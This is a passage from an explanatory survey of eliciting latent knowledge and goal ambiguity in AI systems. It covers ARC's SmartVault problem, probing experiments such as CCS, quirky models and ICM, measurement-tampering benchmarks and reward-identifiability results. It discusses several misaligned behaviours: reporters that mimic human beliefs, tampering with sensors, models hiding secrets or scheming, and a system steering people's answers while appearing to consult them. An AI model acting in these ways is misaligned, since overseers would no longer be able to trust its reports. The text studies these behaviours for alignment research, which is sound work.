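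The breaker replies with a reporter that starts with the simulator's answers and adjusts them until the correlation disappears. To do this with little compute, the reporter must predict people's errors without running the full predictor many times. A model only somewhat larger than the human model might be enough. Christiano and colleagues admit that this counterexample is "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

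### The 2022 contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. The awards totalled $274,000. A winning proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning ideas, though some of these counterexamples required more pessimistic assumptions.

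The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help another AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but a reporter could instead hide a code in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up a fake image in one second, then halves the time on each new attempt, until the tenth image goes up between two camera frames. On that attempt the simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "there", although little has changed in the vault. Taylor and colleagues had suggested a similar constraint, which depends on similar situations having similar internal states. But if the predictor stored facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change its internal state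 while describing a very different situation.

### Several reporters

Some proposals train several reporters and compare them. Only one reporter then has to be the translator, but the number of reporters must be manageable, and the proposal needs a way to identify the translator that doesn't rely on people's answers about disputed scenes.

One idea from the contest was to give each reporter a random subset of the predictor's internal variables, in the hope that some reporters could translate but not simulate. Suppose each variable has an even chance of being in a subset. If the translator needs 20 particular variables, about one subset in a million ($2^{20}$) contains them all. If the simulator can recover the video from any one of 100 other variables, only one subset in $2^{100}$ excludes them all. Developers would then need about $2^{120}$, or $10^{36}$, reporters to expect one that could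 translate but not simulate. With fewer, any reporter that could translate could almost certainly simulate too, and the method provides no way to tell whether it had learned to translate or to simulate.

Other entrants proposed training reporters on different data or from different random seeds and keeping those that agree. In a group of nine simulators and one translator, this would discard the translator. The Alignment Research Center objects that the method can help only if the group already contains translators, and that producing even one would solve most of the problem.

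Three winning entries proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The translator might be the simplest reporter for a weak predictor, and each later reporter would then need only a small update. This could work with a modest number of reporters, and nobody would have to choose among them because only the last would be used. But a predictor might acquire an entirely new way of predicting that it uses only slightly at first. The reporter would need a large addition all at once to translate it, and a simulator for that part might be simpler. The final reporter's answers could then be honest about some facts and not others.

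DivDis and concept extrapolation would train reporters to disagree on unlabelled scenes. Armstrong claims that one human answer could then settle many cases. Two reporters would be enough if training found exactly the translator and the simulator. But a reporter can also disagree with the simulator by answering "gone" for an arbitrary set of unlabelled scenes. Benoit and colleagues' results on diverse hypotheses suggest that training more reporters would not guarantee finding a translator.

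Asking a human to choose also fails in the vault. In CoinRun, a human could choose by comparing two pictures, but the vault scenes that score highest under each reporter could both show a diamond on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues describe "model splintering", the problem from which Armstrong developed concept extrapolation, as the other half of ontology identification. They say it assumes a partial translation between two models that already covers clear cases such as a stolen diamond. Concept extrapolation might therefore help decide what counts as a diamond in strange cases, once a translator for ordinary cases exists.

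For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating an action as unsafe if any reporter describes tampering. This applies pessimism to reporters. It doesn't require identifying the translator, because a simulator is unlikely to report tampering that people would not have noticed. At least one reporter still has to detect the problem, and Christiano and colleagues don't specify how many reporters would be needed.

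The method can also block too many safe actions. If each of 100 reporters had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject 63% of safe actions. Christiano and colleagues warn that it no longer makes sense to trust alarms if developers train reporters to raise them, or "to be diverse for diversity's sake". This is a problem for combining the method with DivDis, because a reporter trained to disagree may raise an alarm whether or not anyone has tampered with the camera.

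### How strict the standard should be

ARC requires a strategy to work in the worst case. A strategy fails if, in any plausible case, even an unlikely one, the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer although the predictor has the information for the right one. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works for AI systems at human level could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to replace it. They also find it quicker to test ideas on paper than by experiment. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

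This may be stricter than practice requires. A counterexample shows that training could produce the simulator, not that it would. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of optimist. One expects that reporters trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly, or that some other practical method will work. The other expects that people can manage with weaker AI systems, which could then help solve the problem for stronger ones. Christiano and colleagues themselves think that a combination of practical methods might be enough for ontology identification, but almost certainly not for large models that also do their own optimization.

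The worst-case standard is a good way to discover what a strategy depends on, but finding out how often training produces a simulator in real networks requires experiments.

### Explaining the normal case

The Alignment Research Center then turned to a method that would not need people to judge the disputed scenes. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting scenes in which no tampering occurred and using the model's weights to explain why it predicts a steady image of a diamond. Developers would then test whether the same explanation applies to a new scene.

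The normal explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same but the explanation no longer applies. Unlike out-of-distribution detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for an unusual reason behind the model's prediction. It would probably also flag some harmless cases, such as the vault protecting the diamond by briefly moving it somewhere safer, because the normal explanation would not cover them.

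The plan needed a precise definition of "explanation", a way to test whether an explanation covers a new case, and a way to find explanations. The Alignment Research Center thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible. It suggested first trying to detect inputs that use a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

By 2026 the emphasis had changed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an account by one member of the Alignment Research Center, describes work on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. A simple example is estimating whether numbers below $2^{30}$ tend to have an even number of prime factors (scored +1) or an odd number (−1). Suppose that, of 1,000 numbers checked, 530 have an even number of prime factors and 470 have an odd number. Ordinary sampling would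 estimate an average score of 0.06 for all the numbers. The new estimate starts at zero and counts only the numbers checked, which gives $60/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000006.

ARC hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour in this way, even if no test has produced such behaviour, and then train the model to reduce that probability. It has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights. Training adds structure that such a method must account for, and ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

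Another difficulty, raised in comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that an explanation of a model would have to include any hidden scheming, even though the scheming did not affect the model's performance, without spending effort on countless other irrelevant details. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the search for explanations "an ambitious bet".

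The plan also needs a mathematical standard for which behaviour is good, which is the most neglected part of the agenda according to the Alignment Research Center account. The standard would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, much as ELK has to distinguish the translator from the simulator.

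## Experiments on recovering what a model knows

To test a method for eliciting latent knowledge, researchers need a model that knows something its answers don't reveal, and they need to know the right answers themselves. Most tests use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The probe plays the same role as the reporter in the SmartVault and has the same weakness, since its training can fit several ideas of what it should detect equally well.

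### Searching for consistent answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth inside a model without using any labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimizes the average of

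$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. A probe that gives both statements 0.5 is perfectly consistent but has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards certain answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS's training loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so Burns and colleagues scored it by whichever reading was more accurate.

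They also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result comes closest to eliciting knowledge that a model doesn't express, but the evidence comes largely from UnifiedQA, because the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models.

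*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy CCS's consistency condition, although the case for CCS was that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe that outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others, has a loss of zero. This is another case of underspecification, in which every way of dividing the questions in two is a rival hypothesis. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

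Farquhar and colleagues therefore deliberately added prominent features. In a task that involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. When the prompt gave only a general description of her views, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her answers on the relevant questions. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

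Alice is a bigger problem than the banana because her beliefs are as consistent as the truth. Representing what people believe helps a model predict human writing, so a search for consistent beliefs could find a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS by grouping similar pairs of statements and normalizing each group separately. This can remove a distraction like the banana, but the most prominent remaining feature is not guaranteed to be knowledge.

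### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that sometimes give a wrong answer even though they know the right one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given the name Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

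In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt and correct labels, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. Two hypotheses fit the training labels, since a probe could detect either the correct answer or what the model was about to say, and these are the same when Alice is in the prompt. With Bob in the prompt, a probe that detected what the model was about to say would repeat Bob's mistakes.

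The score compares a probe's AUC with a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53 on the hard questions. The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt, which averaged 0.87. The best method averaged 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. Most of the probes had therefore learned to detect something closer to the truth than to the model's output, although their labels did not favour the truth.

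The best method used labels. CCS can learn from questions without labels, but this gave it no advantage here. It recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions and only 15% after training on all the questions, which is its intended use.

Probes on a network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on questions like those in training, a rule that needs no labels for Bob. They also found that an anomaly detector fitted to Alice's easy questions could often flag Bob's answers. It did less well on tasks where Alice's and Bob's answers hardly differed, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting the name.

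*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the main test on Mamba, a model that does not use the usual transformer architecture. A simple supervised probe reached an AUC of 0.76 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.69 for a transformer, so the finding is not limited to transformers.

The result may still depend on how the models became quirky. They had presumably learned most of the relevant facts in their original training, and the fine-tuning then changed them only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues let fine-tuning change all the weights, the best method's average fell from 76% to 69%, on a slightly smaller set of models. A model that had learned to please its supervisors over a long period of training might store the truth in a form that is harder to recover.

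### Real diamonds and fake ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets that model tampering like that in the SmartVault. Each example has several measurements that should indicate whether some outcome occurred. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements are always right. In the *untrusted* examples, they may all be positive either because the outcome occurred (a *real positive*) or because something interfered with them (a *fake positive*). The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without correct labels for the untrusted examples.

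One dataset consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock after the protector has altered the other two measurements so that they always look right. In another dataset, the task is to judge whether a function is correct, given some tests. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

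One of the other two datasets consists of stories about an AI system that has to make a profit but may deceive the auditors instead. GPT-4's output determines both what the auditors would find and whether the profit was real, so the "truth" depends on a single model. The other dataset is a deliberately convoluted exercise in rewriting texts.

The rival hypotheses are "the outcome occurred" and "all the measurements are positive". They agree on every trusted example, and a model trained to predict the measurements has learned the second one thoroughly. On three of the datasets, some methods distinguished real from fake positives better than simple baselines did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on the correct answers. On the stories, some baselines did worse than chance. No method made much progress on the functions, mainly because the models predicted the test results poorly.

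Several of the methods look for traces of tampering, such as measurements that contradict each other because the tampering only partly succeeded. This seems sensible, but it requires failed attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues consider the function and rewriting datasets less realistic because they contain no failures that leave strong evidence.

The datasets would also suit the diversified classifiers described earlier, with the trusted examples as labelled data and the untrusted ones as target data. But the proportions are awkward for DivDis, which looks for two rules whose predictions share no information. In the diamond training data, 40% of the untrusted programs are real positives, 10% are fake positives and the rest have at least one negative measurement, so the predictions of the two rival rules share about 0.61 bits. Even if training found the right pair, someone would have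 to choose between them by labelling programs on which they disagree, and the benchmark assumes that nobody can label those programs.

The researchers' post, *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, describes measurement tampering detection as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, and their best guess was that it is the most important and tractable one. A critique in *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that nobody can construct measurements robust and redundant enough for this approach for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do. Such measurements are easy to imagine for a diamond in a vault, but not for a research strategy or an economic policy.

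### Labels that predict one another

More recent work lets a language model label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I(D).$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept the model has learned. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to an arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions.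 It keeps changes that improve the score and usually rejects the rest.

Models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones. Their accuracy was 77.0% compared with 78.1% on checking solutions to mathematics problems, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on common misconceptions. CCS scored 67% and 63% on the same two tasks. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and coding.

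In another test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right only 60% of the time. With ICM, the model was right about 80% of the time, as good as with training on correct labels. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's judgment of the writing.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with an invented person who prefers poems that mention the sun. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, and it did no better than chance because it had no way to know about this preference and coherence could not reveal it. In the terms of the 2016 proposals, ICM picks the most natural reading of a task without asking the user, which works only if the user had that reading in mind.

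Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods came close to the same results. On a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, showing the model one example with a random label worked nearly as well as showing it several with correct labels. They also point out that the consistency rule for the misconceptions dataset leaks information because it groups together answers that have the same correct label. If the model recognizes one answer in a group as false, it can label the others correctly without judging them separately. Good scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that a method could recover knowledge people lack.

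*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested elicitation methods on three harder challenges: features more prominent than truth, training sets in which nearly all the examples had the same label, and questions without an objective answer. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, including methods that learn from easy questions with labels. Canavan and colleagues also combined several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one would have found the truth, but this helped only partly.

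*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains theoretically why ICM and related methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, under which coherent labels are those with a short description. ICM therefore favors labels that are simple in the model's own terms, but the ELK report had already explained why the simplest reporter might be the human simulator.

Some evidence suggests that coherence can pick out opinions as well as truths. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM labels for how different groups answer opinion surveys worked as well as the real answers (71.7% versus 71.2% accuracy on one survey and 81.9% versus 81.0% on another), though ICM didn't help for every group. This is useful for predicting opinions, but it also means that a population's beliefs can form the kind of coherent set that ICM searches for. If experts shared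 a mistaken theory, labels that followed it throughout could score higher than the true labels.

### When nobody has the answers

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of models trained to keep secrets. One family conceals what it knows about the user's gender. Techniques that used only the models' outputs and techniques that examined their internals both helped an auditor uncover the secrets. The researchers could easily score the auditor's success because they had chosen the secrets.

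The same is true in some way of all these experiments. They show that a model can represent the truth in a form that a simple method can recover, even when the model's output is false. This was not obvious in advance and counts against the most pessimistic view of ELK. But Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not practically use questions that defeat human experts, because they would have had no correct answers to measure progress against. They used harder questions of a familiar kind instead.

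The substitute can't separate the two reporters that matter most, the direct translator and the human simulator. Bob's mistakes rule out a probe that repeats whatever the model says, but they don't rule out a human simulator, which detects what a well-informed person would believe, because such a person also knows that 23 + 45 is 68. On any question that experimenters can answer from their own knowledge, the human simulator scores as well as the direct translator. The blog test goes a little further by excluding a simulator of the people who guessed, but it works only because someone had recorded the answer.

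The experimenters' knowledge also helps them decide which method to trust and when to stop. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the dataset of helpful answers, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the run finished. Without the correct labels, they could not have seen this and would have had no fair way to decide to stop at 75%.

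## Whether ambiguity over inputs can reach ambiguity about goals

Most of the methods described so far try to find out which property of an input the labels track. The 2016 agenda also hoped that detecting ambiguity would help settle what a system should aim for. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. The intended goal is among the hypotheses the system considers.
2. The rival goals disagree about some input that the system can find or generate.
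3. A person can say which goal is right about that input.
4. A manageable number of such questions is enough.
5. The system then acts on the goal that the answers select.

If all five are true, a system that detects and resolves disagreements ends up with the intended goal. They were roughly true in Aligned AI's CoinRun experiment, but that game had one known ambiguity and a coin that anyone could see.

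### Goals that predict the same behaviour

A broad enough hypothesis class will almost certainly contain the intended goal, and human behaviour provides a huge amount of evidence about what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to turn this evidence into a reward function. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a broad class also contains rival hypotheses that predict exactly the same human behaviour as the intended goal.

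They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer can see only the policy, $p(R)$. Now let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

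A person who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way therefore behaves identically. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever it rains. At least four explanations predict this:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Picks the best action |
| To get wet | Picks the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows fixed rules |
| To do exactly what they in fact do | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

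Watching the person for longer, or in other weather, would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy. In the tank example, by contrast, a single photograph of a bright, empty forest was enough to separate "tank" from "bright".

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs to a program for $p$ and $R$ gives a program for $-p$ and $-R$, so the opposite explanation is almost as simple. The fixed-rules explanation is probably simpler than either, because any explanation has to determine the policy and this one contains hardly anything else. A sensible explanation also has to separate preferences from mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence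 how much people will pay for things, and a full explanation would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since an artificial one could encode the right answer as a single character. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is a conjecture supported by examples.

Asking people what they want doesn't remove the ambiguity, because their answers are behaviour too. Someone who wants to stay dry and plans well would say they want to stay dry, and so would someone who wants to get wet but always picks the worst action. An observer can treat the answer as evidence of the person's goal only by assuming that people usually say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because observation alone can't justify it. They argue that people must share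 some normative assumptions, since they often agree about one another's preferences.

Adding an assumption that rules out the person who longs to get wet seems easy and safe, but ordinary cases are harder. Someone who resolves to stop smoking but keeps buying cigarettes may value smoking more than they admit, or may be acting against their own values. Assuming that people are mostly rational doesn't settle how much of this behaviour is a mistake.

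Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a similar ambiguity in a much narrower setting. A user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an AI system sees only the choices. Suppose the user mistakes a quarter of failures for successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 55% of the time, since $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55$. The user will make the same pattern of choices as an unbiased user whose option works 55% of the time. No method that uses only the choices can tell these two users apart better than by guessing.

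The system can do better by intervening if the bias depends on what the user already believes, as confirmation bias does. In the test that Biechy and colleagues propose, the system makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives it up, but a user who reinterprets the failures as successes keeps choosing it. The same test may reveal nothing about a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. If a user overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure, a run of forced failures affects them exactly as it would an unbiased user.

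### What different kinds of data can separate

Even if designers know exactly how a person plans, the person's behaviour may not determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains uncertain after an unlimited amount of data of different kinds:

| Data | What it leaves open |
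|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions of a noisy planner, who takes better actions more often | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between any two possible stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | The rewards for impossible events, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, more |

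*Potential shaping* adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The added terms cancel along any path, except for the starting state's term, so the best plan stays the same.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because how often a person chooses one option over another indicates how strongly they prefer it. If a person chooses A over B 99% of the time and C over D only 60% of the time, the first preference is stronger. This inference works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues consider it unlikely that they follow it exactly.

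Much of this ambiguity is harmless. If the environment stays the same, nearly all the kinds of data studied are enough to find a best policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show only which outcome is better, and choosing between gambles requires knowing how much better it is.

A change in the environment can make the ambiguity matter a great deal. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. A person's decision to press it depends only on the average reward, so a reward of 1 for each outcome fits their actions as well as 11 for A and −9 for B. If the button later always leads to B, pressing it is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and −9 under the second.

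Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the effects of an action have changed, a reward function can fit the original demonstrations perfectly and still give the action any expected reward. The result requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. It applies to data on what people do but not to their comparisons of arbitrary stretches of behaviour, so asking the person to compare A with B directly would resolve the ambiguity. Data from several environments can also help, as can combining kinds of data that leave different aspects of the reward ambiguous.

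These results support the premise that rival goals disagree somewhere, as long as the designers know how the person plans and can ask about the right situations. Researchers who study language models can often create such situations. To test preference models, which often serve as reward models, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) created pairs of answers that isolate a single suspect feature. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The pairs exposed this disagreement only because the researchers already had a list of features to test.

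If the data don't determine which values a model learns, some other factor must. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, to find the highest and lowest rated. Reward models built on different base models differed systematically in the values they favoured. The base models' own word probabilities showed the same patterns, so pretraining had probably influenced the result. A system like this doesn't give equal weight to all the goals that fit its data, and it may give very little to the intended one.

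### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating what they want. They usually have particular conditions in mind and may forget others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method of the same name that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the training environment, not as a definition of the goal everywhere.

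In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights in the reward that she writes and $w^*$ the weights that express what she wants. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta \, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}),$$

where $\tilde{\phi}$ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, such as how much grass it crosses, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since there is no lava in training, the entry for lava in $\tilde{\phi}$ is always zero. A true weight of −100 on lava therefore explains what Alice wrote exactly as well as a weight of +100. The robot considers both possible and plans for the worst, so it drives around the lava.

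Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with Grice's account of conversation, in which a listener interprets a remark by considering what else the speaker might have said. Their comparison partly fills in Arbital's unfinished suggestion about "Gricean implication".

The tests used simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. With a separate sensor for each type of terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, each type of terrain produced 50 noisy measurements and no sensor identified lava. The robot did nearly as well when Alice's reward depended directly on these measurements, but worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognized only grass, dirt and targets and sometimes mistook lava for a target.

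This is some of the most direct evidence that ambiguity about inputs can become useful uncertainty about goals. When the robot is uncertain about lava, it is uncertain about what Alice wants, even though she never mentioned lava. But like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the robot would also miss good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving the problem, but left this to future work.

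Planning for the worst is also less straightforward with goals than with facts, because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose one possible reward function gives 10 for crossing a bridge and 8 for walking round, and another gives 2 and 4:

| | Crossing | Walking round | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 10 | 8 | Crossing |
| Second reward function | 2 | 4 | Walking round |
| Second reward function plus 10 | 12 | 14 | Walking round |

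With the first two rows, the worst values are 2 for crossing and 4 for walking round, so a pessimistic robot walks round. Adding 10 to both numbers in the second reward function doesn't change which option it ranks higher, but the worst values become 10 and 8, and the robot crosses. Asking Alice which option she prefers can't show which version to use. The designer has to choose a reference point, such as the robot's average behaviour in training. That reference point worked best in the experiments, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right one to depend on the situation.

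### Questions without a settled answer

People can easily answer many questions about goals, such as whether a robot should drive into lava. They can't answer others, for two very different reasons.

People may be unable to answer a question for two reasons. The first is that they can't see the relevant facts, as when a thief puts a perfect picture in front of the vault's camera. The question still has an answer, and better evidence would help people find it. The second is that people have no settled or shared view, in which case more evidence may change nothing.

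Armstrong and Mindermann collect examples from psychology. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The order of survey questions can affect what people say about their own values.

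A system could partly distinguish the two cases by asking again. If a person's answer changes after they learn what the camera missed, they lacked information. If it changes when the system asks the same questions in a different order, their view was probably not settled. A system that controls the order then has some control over the answer, and could appear to consult people while getting the answers that suit the goal it already favoured.

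In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one objection is that if a concept such as "diamond" has no true boundary, there is no fact for a safety guarantee to be about. One reply is that the boundary can leave some cases undecided. For example, people need not decide whether a diamond is still the same diamond after a machine takes it apart into molecules and puts it back together.

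That seems right for the vault, since a cautious system can protect a diamond without dismantling it. Caution is less helpful when every action is controversial. A hospital system that has to allocate the last intensive-care bed can't avoid the question, because leaving the bed empty is also a decision. Someone has to choose how to settle the disagreement, such as by a vote or a fixed rule. This choice is another normative assumption, and the system can't discover the right one by finding more inputs on which hypotheses disagree.

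### How many questions a goal needs

A system with a good prior might not need many questions to identify even a complicated goal. Suppose its prior gives the intended goal a weight of one in $2^{1000}$, and each yes-or-no question eliminates half of the remaining weight. About 1,000 questions would then be enough, far fewer than the comparisons that developers collect to train a reward model.

The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the prior. *Magical Categories* explains why with a picture of a camouflaged tank. The picture is a positive example only relative to a particular concept, so nothing in the picture itself marks it as positive. Many concepts fit any realistic set of labels, so a system has to favour some of them before it sees the labels, and those may not include the one the user had in mind.

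A designer can reduce the number of questions by restricting the possible goals. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified in advance, so with ten features the system has only ten weights to learn. But if the designer leaves out a feature that matters, realizability fails because no set of weights gives the true reward.

Even a finite number of questions can be too many. Biechy and colleagues' test for confirmation bias limits the number of forced failures, but its guarantee applies only to a user who starts out nearly certain. Suppose the user's chance of noticing a failure is the square of their remaining doubt. To guarantee an error rate of 5%, the test then needs a user who has already seen about 120 successes in a row. An unbiased user with the same experience would need about 120 forced failures before expecting the option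 to work only half the time. This is acceptable in a simulation, but few people would tolerate an assistant that deliberately failed them so often.

Skalse and colleagues leave this question open because their results assume unlimited data. One problem they list for future work is determining how much a realistic amount of data reveals about a reward.

### Knowing the goal and pursuing it

The last premise is true by construction in some systems. Aligned AI's agent, for example, trained directly on the coin reward once a person had chosen it. The premise is harder to satisfy when the system has learned its own goal and the designers can influence that goal only through further training.

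In a comment on the Arbital article about ambiguous inductions, Paul Christiano suggested that detecting ambiguity might not be the main difficulty. His first instinct was to build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to ask for clarification. He argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two possible classifications of an unfamiliar image. If so, the system can already find the ambiguity, and the problem is to make it act on what the person would say.

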